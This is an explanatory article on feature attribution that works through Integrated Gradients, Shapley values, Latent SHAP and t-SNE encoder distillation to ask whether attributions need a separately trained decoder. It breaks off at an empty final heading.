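# Whether feature-attribution explanations need a separately trained decoder

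## What feature attribution is and where a decoder can enter it

Feature attribution explains what a trained machine-learning model computed for a particular input by scoring how much each feature of the input contributed to a chosen output. The features may be the pixels of an image, the words of a film review or the columns of a loan application. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes feature attribution from data attribution, which scores the examples a model learned from, and from component attribution, which scores internal parts such as neurons. Developers use feature scores to debug models. People who act on a model's output can use them too. For example, a doctor could learn which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis.

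The model under study, here called the explained model, stays fixed while the explanation is made. Some attribution methods use only this model, either running it on altered inputs or taking its gradients. Others first train a separate network, here called a decoder, that turns an input or an internal code into an explanation, a reconstruction or a new model input. Training a decoder takes data and computing time, and the decoder can introduce errors of its own. Whether one is needed depends on what the attribution scores are supposed to explain.

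### Baselines and two formulas

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, for how much each feature contributes to a model's prediction relative to some alternative. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) points out that people who blame an event on a cause implicitly compare it with what would have happened without the cause. Most networks cannot run with a pixel missing, so the comparison uses a reference input called the baseline, which for images is often all black. The paper recommends a baseline on which the model's score is close to zero, because the numbers then divide the prediction itself among the features.

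The gradient, which measures how steeply the output rises as a feature rises, looks like a natural score. It fails where the model goes flat. Take a model with one feature whose output climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. For a model $F$, the Integrated Gradients score of feature $i$ is

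$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, as it should be. The feature scores always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. Between 20 and 300 gradient calls approximate the integral well enough, and the network needs no modification.

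The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint cost among players. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give a procedural reading of it: put the features in a random order, add them one at a time, and credit each with the change in output when it arrives. The score is the average credit over all orders. If $N$ is the set of $n$ features and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present, then

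$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The formula does not specify what the model outputs when features are absent. In the simplest version, Baseline Shapley, each absent feature takes its baseline value.

Both methods can be carried out by hand on the function $z = 2x_1 + x_2$, at the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). For Integrated Gradients, the gradient is 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$ everywhere on the line from the baseline to the input, and each feature changes by 1, so the scores are 2 and 1. For the Shapley value, the output is 0 with neither feature present, 2 with $x_1$ alone, 1 with $x_2$ alone and 3 with both. Adding $x_1$ raises the output by 2 whether it is added first or second, and adding $x_2$ raises it by 1, so the scores are again 2 and 1. Both calculations use only the function, the input and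 the baseline, so neither involves a decoder.

The two methods give different results when features interact. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, while the Shapley value assigns one half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues think it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. The Shapley value also takes far more computation to calculate exactly. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, a single ordering of them takes about 10,000 runs of the network, and there are 10,000 factorial orderings. In practice people sample a few orderings and accept the error.

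### Encoders, latents and decoders

An encoder is a function that turns an input into a code, usually a shorter list of numbers. A latent is one coordinate of that code. An autoencoder combines an encoder network with a decoder network that maps the code back to an approximation of the input. In *MEDAL*, Chang, Zikry and Allen (2026) write the pair as $e: \mathbb{R}^p \to \mathbb{R}^r$ and $d: \mathbb{R}^r \to \mathbb{R}^p$, with $r$ smaller than $p$, and train the decoder to make the reconstruction error $\lVert x - d(e(x)) \rVert^2$ small.

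Biologists often draw thousands of cells as points on a flat map, using techniques such as t-SNE that place similar cells close together. The map comes with no function for placing a new cell on it or for recovering a cell's measurements from its point. Chang and colleagues train an encoder to reproduce the map's coordinates almost exactly and a decoder to recover the measurements from those coordinates. The decoder is useful because a large reconstruction error at a point indicates that the two-dimensional map has lost a lot of information there.

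The function $z = 2x_1 + x_2$ is a small encoder with two features and one latent. It maps (1, 1), (1.5, 0) and (0, 3) all to 3, so a decoder that receives only the 3 cannot determine which input produced it. At best, it can return something typical of its training data. The scores of 2 and 1 do not depend on how accurately the decoder reconstructs the input, because they describe how the inputs affect the latent, while the decoder maps the latent back to the inputs.

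### Which link the scores explain

Every attribution assigns scores to a set of things to account for some quantity. *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020), an open-source library of attribution methods, groups its methods by what they score and which quantity the scores account for. Primary attribution scores the inputs by their contribution to the model's output. Neuron attribution scores the inputs by their contribution to the activity of one hidden neuron. Layer attribution scores the neurons of a hidden layer by their contribution to the output.

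Scoring how much each input feature contributes to a latent requires only the encoder, because the encoder computes the latent from the input. *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations* (Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari, 2022) treats each component of a code as an output node and takes its gradient with respect to the input, without considering a downstream task. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gets feature scores for whole representations from a simple wrapper around existing attribution methods. To apply Integrated Gradients to a single latent, one changes only $F$ in the formula, replacing it with one coordinate of the encoder. *MEDALLION* (Jung, He and colleagues, 2026) does this even for encoders that come with a trained decoder.

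Scoring latents for a prediction requires something that converts a change in a latent into a change in the prediction. If the latents are the activations of one of the explained model's own layers, the later layers do this. One can write the model as $f(x) = h(g(x))$, where $g$ runs up to the chosen layer and $h$ covers the rest, and apply an attribution method to $h$. Similarly, *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) introduces conductance, which measures how much of an Integrated Gradients attribution flows through a given hidden unit, using only gradients of the explained model.

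Latents from outside the explained model have no such route to the prediction. Suppose the explained model computes $y = x_1 - x_2$, and someone wants to know how much $z = 2x_1 + x_2$ contributed to $y$ as $z$ went from 0 to 3. The model accepts only $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the user must first choose an input $(x_1, x_2)$ for each value of $z$. Choosing $(z/3, z/3)$ keeps $y$ at zero and gives $z$ a score of 0, while $(z/2, 0)$ gives a score of 1.5 and $(0, z)$ gives −3. The encoder maps all three inputs back to exactly $z$, so only knowledge of the data could decide between them. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly always equal in practice, the score of 0 is the sensible one, and a decoder trained on such data would learn to produce nearly equal inputs.

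de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data*, turn this into a general recipe. They assume an encoder from inputs to readable latents and an approximate inverse $\tilde{x}(z)$ that leads back, and they compute Shapley values for the combined function $f(\tilde{x}(z))$. For each subset of latents they keep those values from the input at hand, take the remaining latents from another data point, map the mixture back to an input and run the model on it. The inverse may be the trained decoder of an autoencoder. It may also be the inverse Fourier transform, which recovers an image from its spatial frequencies exactly and requires no training at all.

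The inverse is avoidable too. *Latent SHAP* (Bitton, Malach and colleagues, 2022) estimates the model's output for an edited set of readable features as a weighted average of outputs the model has already given, with more weight on samples whose readable features are similar. This link therefore needs some way to get from latents to a prediction, and a trained decoder is one of several options.

### The jobs a trained decoder can do

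A decoder's most direct job is to output the attribution scores. Zhang and colleagues describe masking models, which are trained once on many inputs and then produce the scores for a new input in a single forward pass. Such a network is called an amortised explainer because the computation used to train it is spread over all later explanations. Its output is a reconstructed explanation, meaning that the network predicts the attribution instead of calculating it on the explained model.

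A decoder can rebuild the input from a code, as in *MEDAL*. This shows the user what information the code has kept but assigns no scores. A decoder can also turn edited readable features back into an input for the model, as in the method of de Mijolla and colleagues. Lahiri, Alipour and colleagues (2022) pursue the same goal in *Combining Counterfactuals With Shapley Values To Explain Image Models* by generating counterfactual images and using them to estimate the Shapley values of annotated, readable features.

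The remaining step is to fill in the features that the Shapley calculation has removed. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ways to do it: draw the missing values at random from the data, draw values that fit the features still present, or draw them according to the causal structure of the data. Random draws need only a dataset, but drawing values that fit is harder. Sundararajan and Najmi examine a version that averages the model's output over the training examples that agree with the input on the features still present. With continuous measurements, the input itself may be the only such example, and then every feature receives the same score, whatever the model computes. A generative network that has learned which values go together can avoid this, which is the argument for training one.

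The word "decoder" also has meanings that don't bear on this question. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (Zaqy and Bent, 2026) uses it for a fixed, untrained formula that turns a network's raw outputs into an angle or a direction. The model being explained may also contain its own decoder, as a translation network does, and using that decoder adds no outside component. "Decoder-only" refers to the architecture of most current language models and is unrelated to how they are explained.

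Some auxiliary models are trained surrogates rather than decoders. A surrogate imitates another model so that the imitation can be explained. LIME, a widely used attribution method, fits a small linear model to the explained model's outputs around one input and takes the scores from its coefficients. The encoder that Jung and colleagues fit to an existing t-SNE map is also a surrogate.

### What it would mean to require one

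The claim that attribution requires a decoder can mean that the scores are undefined without one. This is true of the contribution of $z$ to $x_1 - x_2$, which requires a map from $z$ back to the inputs or a substitute for that map. But the contribution of $x_1$ to $z$ can be defined without a decoder.

The claim can also mean that the scores are defined but can't be computed in practice. This is true of exact Shapley values for 10,000 pixels, and a shorter code and an amortised explainer both address the problem. But the problem is specific to the method, because Integrated Gradients can compute scores for the same pixels in at most a few hundred calls.

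Or the claim may be only that the scores are less useful without a decoder. Bitton and colleagues and de Mijolla and colleagues both consider a classifier that labels photographs of faces as attractive or not. A map of important pixels can be computed for it, but the map does not tell the user whether the classifier relied on the person's age or gender. This objection is easily confused with the claim that pixel scores are ill-defined. It does not support that claim, and showing that Integrated Gradients runs without a decoder does not answer the objection.

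Three tests help settle which approach is better for a given purpose. Usability is whether the intended readers can understand the explanation and act on it, and whether someone is willing to spend the resources it requires. Fidelity is how accurately the explanation reflects what the explained model does. The library of Kokhlikyan and colleagues includes a measure called infidelity, which is the average squared error when the scores are used to predict how small changes to the input change the output. For $z = 2x_1 + x_2$, scores of 2 and 1 correctly predict that lowering $x_1$ by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.2. Swapped scores would predict a fall of 0.1. The measure is harder to interpret on real networks, because Sundararajan and colleagues found that empirical tests could not separate a faulty attribution method from a misbehaving model or from the effects of unnatural inputs.

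The last test is how much the result depends on the user's choices. Moving the baseline in the example from (0, 0) to (0, 1) changes the scores from 2 and 1 to 2 and 0, without any change to the model. Even the usual baseline of zeros can mislead, according to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), because the meaning of zero is often arbitrary. A trained decoder adds more choices, including its architecture, its training data and the size of its code.

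## The case against a decoder: attribution through the encoder alone

t-SNE turns measured features into two coordinates per data point. Explaining which genes put a cell in its place on the map means explaining that computation. A decoder maps coordinates back to genes, so it adds nothing to the explanation. If the explanation uses the decoder's output, the attribution scores describe the decoder as well as the map. Jung and colleagues make this argument in *MEDALLION* and also measure how the attributions change when the encoder is trained with a decoder.

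### Distilling a map into an encoder

t-SNE first converts the distances between data points into probabilities that one point is a neighbour of another. A setting called perplexity controls the size of the neighbourhood. The algorithm then scatters the points on a plane and moves them step by step until the neighbour probabilities there match those in the data as closely as possible. Each point's position depends on all the other points, which is why the finished map comes without a function to which one could apply Integrated Gradients. UMAP, a popular alternative to t-SNE, has the same drawback.

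Jung and colleagues supply the missing function through knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the output of a teacher. Here the teacher is the finished map. If $x_i$ holds the features of point $i$ and $z_i$ is its position on the map, they train an encoder $e_\theta$ with adjustable weights $\theta$ to minimise the distillation loss

$$\mathcal{L}_d(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert e_\theta(x_i) - z_i \rVert^2$$

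The encoder is trained to minimize the average squared distance between where it places each point and where t-SNE placed it. A sufficiently flexible network can bring this distance close to zero on the training points. The trained encoder also accepts new cells, so a user can place and explain them without rerunning t-SNE.

Integrated Gradients then runs on each coordinate separately, which gives every feature two scores. Jung and colleagues add the absolute values of these scores, so a gene with scores of 1 and −1 gets a total of 2, whereas a plain sum would give it 0. Bertolini and colleagues had already warned that signed scores can cancel in this way when averaged over the components of a code. Their examples of codes worth explaining include the narrow middle layer of an autoencoder. Attribution to that layer uses only the encoder, even though the autoencoder already has a decoder.

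### Training the encoder together with a decoder

*MEDAL*, by Chang and colleagues, fits the same kind of encoder alongside a decoder $d_\phi$ that rebuilds the features from the two coordinates. The joint loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \phi) = \lambda_d\,\mathcal{L}_d(\theta) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - d_\phi(e_\theta(x_i)) \rVert^2$$

The weight $\lambda_d$ determines how much a mismatch with the map counts in the total loss compared with a poor reconstruction. Suppose the distillation loss is 0.001 and the reconstruction loss is 20. With $\lambda_d = 10$, the mismatch adds only 0.01 to the total, so training will do little to reduce it. With $\lambda_d = 10{,}000$, it adds 10, and training has to reduce it.

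Chang and colleagues rescale each map so that its points lie at a root-mean-square distance of 1 from the centre. They then try weights from 10 to 10,000, pick one that reliably brings the distillation loss down to $9 \times 10^{-6}$ or less, and discard runs that miss this threshold. The threshold corresponds to a typical misplacement of 0.003, or 0.3% of the root-mean-square distance. Across three datasets, larger weights reduce the distillation loss by orders of magnitude while the reconstruction loss rises only modestly.

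The threshold is strict because, if the encoder deviated from the map, the reconstruction error would come partly from information the map had lost and partly from the encoder's misfit. The result would not show how much each contributed.

A strict threshold also leaves the decoder with little influence over the encoder. If the match were perfect, $e_\theta(x_i)$ would equal $z_i$ at every training point, and the reconstruction loss would be the average of $\lVert x_i - d_\phi(z_i) \rVert^2$. That expression doesn't contain the encoder's weights, so the reconstruction term could not favour an encoder that uses the right features over any other that reproduces the map. In practice the match is only nearly perfect, and the reconstruction loss also affects the encoder's weights earlier in training. Two encoders can therefore agree at the training points and still behave differently between those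 points. This matters for Integrated Gradients because its path from the baseline passes through inputs that don't correspond to any real cell or image.

Leaving out the decoder removes about half of the network, because the encoder and decoder in *MEDAL* mirror each other. For a cancer dataset with 20,531 genes, a network with three hidden layers of 256 units on each side has about 10.8 million weights, 5.4 million of them in the decoder. The time saved matters less, because Chang and colleagues needed about 43 minutes to train and compare networks for a range of perplexities on a dataset of some 25,000 cells from *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal.

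### Two decoders for one encoder

Suppose an explanation includes a decoder, and the encoder is $z = 2x_1 + x_2$. The input (1, 1) gives $z = 3$. Decoder A returns $(0.4z,\ 0.2z)$, which is (1.2, 0.6), and decoder B returns $(0.5z,\ 0)$, which is (1.5, 0). Encoding either reconstruction gives 3 again, so the code provides no reason to prefer one decoder to the other. The choice between them depends on the training data. A linear decoder fitted by least squares is A if the two features vary independently and equally around zero, and B if $x_2$ was zero in every training example.

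The Integrated Gradients scores of 2 and 1 stay the same with either decoder, but the squared reconstruction error does not. Substituting each decoder gives

$$E_A = (x_1 - 0.4z)^2 + (x_2 - 0.2z)^2 = 0.2\,(x_1 - 2x_2)^2$$

$$E_B = (x_1 - 0.5z)^2 + x_2^2 = 1.25\,x_2^2$$

At (1, 1), the gradient of $E_A$ is (−0.4, 0.8) and the gradient of $E_B$ is (0, 2.5). With decoder A, raising $x_1$ reduces the error because it moves the input toward the line $x_1 = 2x_2$, where A reconstructs perfectly. With decoder B, $x_1$ has no effect on the error. Anyone who read either gradient as importance scores would conclude that $x_2$ matters more than $x_1$, although $x_1$ matters more in the encoder.

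Attributing the reconstruction instead of its error doesn't remove the problem. Decoder A reconstructs the second feature as $0.2z$, for which Integrated Gradients gives scores of 0.4 and 0.2. Decoder B always returns zero for that feature, so both scores are zero.

Jung and colleagues compute attributions through the encoder alone, because attributions that pass through the reconstruction may reflect both what the map has preserved and how well the decoder recovers it. The gradients of $E_A$ and $E_B$ still correctly identify which features make a particular point hard to rebuild with a particular decoder, but that is a different question.

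### The comparison on handwritten digits

Training with a decoder might improve or harm the encoder, even when the attribution leaves the decoder out. Jung and colleagues tested this on 64-pixel images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They made a t-SNE map of the images, trained one encoder alone and another with a decoder, and computed Integrated Gradients for both. They compared the results with two other methods, which fit simple local models to the map.

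The first alternative to a decoder is BIR (best interpretable rotation). Bibal, Vu and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining t-SNE Embeddings Locally by Adapting LIME*, use it to explain the area around one chosen point. They create artificial points between the chosen point and its neighbours in the data, and use t-SNE to place each new point while the original points stay fixed. After dropping those that land far away, they search for the rotation of the map that a linear model with few non-zero weights can best explain. On a map of 138 countries, the method explained one direction around Spain mainly by purchasing power, healthcare and the number of women in parliament. It found no solution around Denmark or Lithuania. Bibal and colleagues suggest that t-SNE may have misplaced these countries, or that the map may be too non-linear there for a linear model.

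Zikry and Allen's *LIMEADE* also fits sparse linear models to local neighbourhoods of the map. It treats the coordinates as related regression tasks and uses a penalty that keeps or drops each feature for all coordinates together. Neither rival method trains an encoder or a decoder.

Nobody knows how much each pixel contributed to a t-SNE map, so Jung and colleagues used scores from two classifiers as a substitute for the right answer. They trained both classifiers on labelled digits. The first was a neural network with a test accuracy of 98.96%, which they explained with Integrated Gradients. The second was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, with an accuracy of 96.88%. Its importance scores measure how much the splits on a pixel help to separate the classes. The table gives the average agreement per image between each method's scores and those of the classifiers. Pearson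 correlation compares the scores themselves, and Spearman correlation only their ranking.

| Reference and measure | Encoder alone | Encoder trained with decoder | BIR | LIMEADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, Pearson | 0.377 | 0.342 | −0.010 | −0.016 |
| Random forest, Pearson | 0.355 | 0.291 | 0.114 | 0.040 |
| Neural network, Spearman | 0.314 | 0.307 | 0.028 | 0.008 |
| Random forest, Spearman | 0.509 | 0.483 | 0.230 | 0.113 |

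The encoder trained alone does better in every row. Its lead is largest in the Pearson correlation with the random forest, at 0.064. In the Spearman correlation with the neural network, its lead is only 0.007, not much more than the margin of 0.004 that Jung and colleagues report for each of the two correlations.

However, a classifier's importance scores are a proxy and can be wrong about t-SNE, because the classifiers learned from digit labels that t-SNE never receives. Suppose the map places the 4s right beside the 9s. The pixels that close the top of a 9 then matter a lot to the classifier but barely affect the map, so an accurate explanation of the map would disagree with the classifier about them. The map might also arrange the 1s by their slant, which a classifier has good reason to ignore. A higher correlation therefore means that the scores look more like a digit classifier's, not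 necessarily that they explain the map more accurately. Even the best Pearson correlation, 0.377, means that the two sets of scores share only about 14% of their variance.

The choice of reference may also have favoured the two encoders over the other methods. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero in both the encoder and the neural classifier, which by itself creates some agreement. BIR and LIMEADE do not use a baseline. Both agree more closely with the random forest, whose importance scores do not involve Integrated Gradients, but still much less closely than the encoders do. Poorly chosen settings are a less likely explanation, at least for LIMEADE, since Jung and colleagues chose its main setting to give the best attributions for each digit class.

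The comparison covers one dataset and one kind of map, so it is weak evidence that a decoder makes attributions worse. It is better evidence that a decoder isn't needed, because if reconstruction helped the encoder find the right features, the comparison would probably show some sign of it, and all four differences favor the encoder alone.

### What reconstruction error is good for

A decoder is useful for showing how much of a point's data the map has kept, which attribution doesn't show. In the digit experiment, even the attributions from the encoder trained alone explained a t-SNE map that a decoder had helped to choose. Before comparing any explanations, Jung and colleagues chose the map's perplexity by the method of Chang and colleagues, which selects the value with the lowest reconstruction error on held-out images.

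A map's appearance is a poor guide to choosing the number of neighbours in UMAP. Chang and colleagues mapped MNIST with different numbers of neighbours. The map with 6 neighbours separated the training digits sharply but put some held-out digits far from others of their class. The map with 186 neighbours pushed several classes together. Choosing by reconstruction error on held-out digits gave 35 neighbours, which avoided both faults.

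The error can also reveal individual points worth checking. In the digit study, the encoder placed two images of a 1 close to the 2s, and the decoder revealed the problem by rebuilding both as a 2. Integrated Gradients, applied to the encoder, showed that the misplacement came from pixels typical of a 2 but not of a 1.

In biological data, a decoder can reconstruct whole groups of points poorly. Chang and colleagues examined 23,822 cells from the mouse neocortex and found the largest errors among non-neuronal cells, including the endothelial cells that line blood vessels, while the two main classes of neurons were reconstructed more accurately. Most of the variation in this dataset is among the neurons, so two dimensions may capture little of what distinguishes the smaller groups. The same pattern appeared with a different perplexity and with UMAP, so it is unlikely to be specific to one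 map.

Jung and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a t-SNE map of the same data. For several types of neuron, the highest-scoring genes included known markers, which biologists use to recognise a cell type. The same was true of oligodendrocytes, non-neuronal cells that the map represents comparatively well. Astrocytes, another non-neuronal type, had higher reconstruction errors, and their ten highest-scoring genes included no consistent markers. Jung and colleagues advise caution in using those genes to label the cells. Someone who saw only the list of ten genes would have had less reason to doubt it. The encoder's output did give some reason for doubt, because the astrocytes' normalised scores were so low that the researchers ranked the genes within each cell before combining them.

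The contrast between oligodendrocytes and astrocytes suggests that a large reconstruction error can warn of unreliable attributions, but two cell types are too few to show how often the two occur together. The error also depends on the decoder. In the worked example, the error at (1, 1) is 0.2 with decoder A and 1.25 with decoder B, even though the encoder is the same. Chang and colleagues therefore describe the error as relative to both the map and the network's architecture, and they keep the architecture fixed when comparing maps.

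The mouse study and a second study, of 6,912 genes in immune cells from melanoma patients, both used an encoder that had been trained with a decoder. In the melanoma study, the scores identified established markers of B cells, such as CD79B and MS4A1. They also identified NKG7 and GNLY, two markers of natural killer cells, although these cells had no distinct region on the map. Both studies support stopping the attribution at the encoder. However, neither included an encoder trained alone, so they do not show whether training with a decoder changed which genes ranked highest.

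### Errors that a decoder does not remove

An encoder can put every point in the right place while using different features from the original method. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this and add that it is hard to check because there are generally no true attributions to compare against. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal throughout the data, and the map's single coordinate equals $3x_1$ at every point. The encoders $3x_1$, $2x_1 + x_2$ and $3x_2$ all reproduce the map, but at (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives them scores of (3, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 3).

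Held-out data would not distinguish the three encoders if the two features are equal there too. A decoder would not distinguish them either, because it receives the same number from all three and produces the same reconstruction. If t-SNE made the map, the two features should have equal scores, because t-SNE uses only the distances between points and identical features contribute equally to those distances. None of the three encoders gives them equal scores. Genes that switch on together create a milder form of the same ambiguity. A known marker at the top of the list is then plausible, but its score may reflect the genes that switch on with it.

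One remedy is to give up the encoder as well and differentiate t-SNE itself. In *Toward computing attributions for dimensionality reduction techniques*, Scicluna, Grenier and colleagues (2023) follow the gradients through every step by which t-SNE moves its points. To limit the computation, they assume that changing one point's features does not move the others. They tested the method on artificial data whose clusters they had created by shifting a few features, and those features received significantly higher scores than the rest. This tests the method more directly than comparing it with a classifier, because the researchers knew which features had shaped the clusters. However, the same features also scored higher in a cluster where none of them had been shifted, which is a reason for caution.

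Jung and colleagues re-implemented another gradient method, which Corbugy, Marion and Frénay (2024) introduced in *Gradient-based explanation for non-linear non-parametric dimensionality reduction*. The re-implementation took 14 hours on the digits and returned scores near zero everywhere, so Jung and colleagues left it out of the comparison. Given the results on artificial data, this is stronger evidence against that method or its re-implementation than against using t-SNE's gradients in general.

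Zabel, Hennig and Nieselt (2026), in *Visualizing stability*, avoid the assumption that the other points stay put. When t-SNE has finished, small movements of the points no longer improve its cost $C$, so the gradient of $C$ with respect to the positions $z$ is zero. If the data $y$ change slightly, the positions must shift so that this gradient is zero again. Solving for the shift gives

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial y} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 C}{\partial z^2}\right)^{+} \frac{\partial^2 C}{\partial y\,\partial z}$$

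The plus sign denotes a pseudoinverse, which is needed because moving or rotating the whole map leaves the cost unchanged. The result gives the effect of every measurement on every point. In a study of the bacterium *Streptomyces coelicolor* at eight time points, the most influential of 396 genes belonged to the group that produces the antibiotic actinorhodin. These scores describe t-SNE itself rather than an imitation of it. But they are plain derivatives, so they are valid only for small changes and do not divide up the distance from a baseline as Integrated Gradients does. A map of 23,822 cells with 1,000 features each has more than a trillion scores, so Zabel and colleagues use techniques that avoid storing the full table. A distilled encoder, by contrast, can explain one cell at a time.

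Rotation is a problem for the encoder's scores too, because a t-SNE map has no natural orientation, but the sum of absolute scores depends on it. Suppose one gene has scores of 2 and 0 on the two coordinates and another has 1.5 and 1.5. Their totals are 2 and 3, so the second gene ranks higher. After the map is rotated by 45 degrees, the totals are about 2.8 and 2.1, and the order reverses even though every cell has kept its neighbours. He, Wang and Mishne (2026), in *Local Manifold Explanations with Tangent Space Regression*, object more broadly that many methods explain the coordinates of a map instead of the structure of the underlying data. Their alternative fits sparse linear models to the directions in which the data vary around each point, again without a decoder. A simpler fix for the encoder is to use the square root of the summed squares. This is a length, which rotation doesn't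 change, so the two genes score 2 and about 2.1 in any orientation.

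## Explaining a prediction in readable features, with and without an inverse mapping

The scores for a t-SNE map measure how much each gene or pixel contributes to a code. Someone who questions a classifier usually wants to know how much each readable feature contributes to a prediction. For the classifier that labels faces as attractive or not, a user may ask how much "smiling" or "wearing earrings" contributed. The classifier accepts only pixels, so finding out what it would predict for the same face without the smile requires a picture of that face. The strongest argument for a trained decoder is that it can produce this picture from a description of the face in which "smiling" has been lowered.

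### The inverse mapping in LIME and SHAP

Kernel SHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values, fits a linear model to the explained model's outputs on altered inputs, as LIME does. In its altered versions some features keep their values from the input and the rest take values from background data. Both methods can work with readable features in place of the model's own inputs. Bitton and colleagues write the quantity that LIME then minimises as

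$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(h^{-1}(z)) - g(z)\big)^2$$

Here $h$ maps the model's input to a readable description, $z$ is an altered description, and $g$ is the linear model whose coefficients become the scores. The weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for descriptions close to the original. The term $f(h^{-1}(z))$, the model's output for an altered description, is the obstacle because computing it requires $h^{-1}$ to turn that description back into an input. Kernel SHAP contains the same term.

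If the readable features are the words of a film review, mapping them back to an input is trivial, because one can delete a word and run the model on the remaining text. This is much harder for faces, because thousands of different photographs fit the description "smiling, no hat, pointy nose", so $h$ has no true inverse. Bitton and colleagues argue that this is the normal case, since a mapping becomes readable by discarding detail, and they consider methods that require a fully invertible mapping impractical.

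Evaluating $f(h^{-1}(z))$ takes only one suitable picture per description, so $h$ need not be fully invertible. A decoder can supply that picture, even though many others would fit the description. But the decoder must also fill in everything the description leaves out, such as the lighting and the shape of the jaw. If it changes the lighting whenever it removes a smile, the score for smiling includes the effect of the lighting.

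### Splicing two descriptions and decoding the result

The semantic Shapley values of de Mijolla and colleagues accept an approximate inverse. Take a portrait of a smiling person with earrings, and suppose that the user wants the classifier's expected output when only the smile is known. The user encodes the portrait and a second photograph, perhaps of an unsmiling person without earrings, and splices the two codes so that only the smile comes from the portrait. The decoder turns the splice into a picture of the second person smiling, and the classifier runs on that picture. Repeating this with many second photographs and averaging the outputs gives the value of the smile on its own. In symbols, the value of a set $S$ of known latents is

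$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[f\big(\tilde{x}(z_S,\, z'_{\bar S})\big)\Big]$$

where $z$ comes from the portrait, $z'$ comes from the random photograph $x'$, and $\tilde{x}$ is the decoder. The ordinary Shapley formula then turns these values into scores. Even 39 readable features have about 550 billion subsets, so the user still has to sample.

An example shows how the decoder affects the attribution scores. The readable features are $a$ and $b$, the model's inputs are $(a+b,\ a-b)$, and the model returns its first input. The input to be explained has $a = b = 1$, and the baseline has $a = b = 0$. One decoder rebuilds the inputs exactly, while another halves $b$ first, as an image decoder might if it drew every smile too faintly.

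| Features kept | Exact decoder returns | Model output | Halving decoder returns | Model output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| $a$ only | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| $b$ only | (1, −1) | 1 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 |
| both | (2, 0) | 2 | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5 |

With the exact decoder, each feature contributes 1 whether it is added first or second, so both score 1. With the halving decoder, $b$ scores 0.5 and the other feature still scores 1. The model is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the decoder.

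A user can detect this fault. The model returns 2 on the real input and 1.5 on the decoder's rebuilt version, so the scores add up to 1.5 instead of 2. But this check covers only the unedited input. A decoder that returns $(1.5a + 0.5b,\ 0.5a - 0.5b)$ rebuilds the input (2, 0) perfectly and gives scores of 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to 2 but are still wrong. If $a$ and $b$ were equal in every training example, this decoder would have no reconstruction error. Its mistakes appear only when someone edits one feature without the other, and the data then contain no original input to compare with the decoder's output.

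### Latent SHAP and its eight phases

Latent SHAP, Bitton and colleagues' method, replaces the decoder with a weighted average of known outputs, so it needs only the one-way mapping $h$ from pixels to readable features. For the smiling portrait, it would work as follows.

1. Draw a background set of photographs that resembles the classifier's training data.
2. Convert each of them to a readable description with $h$.
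3. Make two kinds of mixture. Replace some pixels in each background photograph with the portrait's pixels, and replace some readable features in each background description with the portrait's features.
4. Run both $h$ and the classifier on the pixel mixtures, so that each one has a readable description and a known prediction.
5. Measure the proximity of every mixed description to every pixel mixture, using the readable features for the comparison.
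6. Estimate the prediction for each mixed description as a weighted average of the known predictions, with more weight on close ones.
7. Average the estimates that share the same set of features from the portrait, which leaves one value for each set.
8. Fit Kernel SHAP's linear model to these values and read the scores from its coefficients.

Latent SHAP avoids the decoder's errors because it never gives the classifier an image generated from the edited description. It still has the problem of running a model on unnatural inputs, because the classifier receives the pixel mixtures from the fourth phase, which are composites of two faces and may not look like any real photograph.

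The sixth phase takes the place of the inverse mapping. If $\pi_j$ is the proximity of pixel mixture $x_j$ to the description $z$, the estimate is

$$\hat{f}(z) = \sum_j \frac{e^{\pi_j}}{\sum_k e^{\pi_k}}\, f(x_j)$$

The fraction is the softmax function, which converts any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. Suppose there are only two mixtures, with proximities of 1.0 and 0.2 and predictions of 0.9 and 0.1. The exponentials are about 2.72 and 1.22, the weights are 0.69 and 0.31, and the estimate is about 0.65.

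### How much the printed formula shrinks the scores

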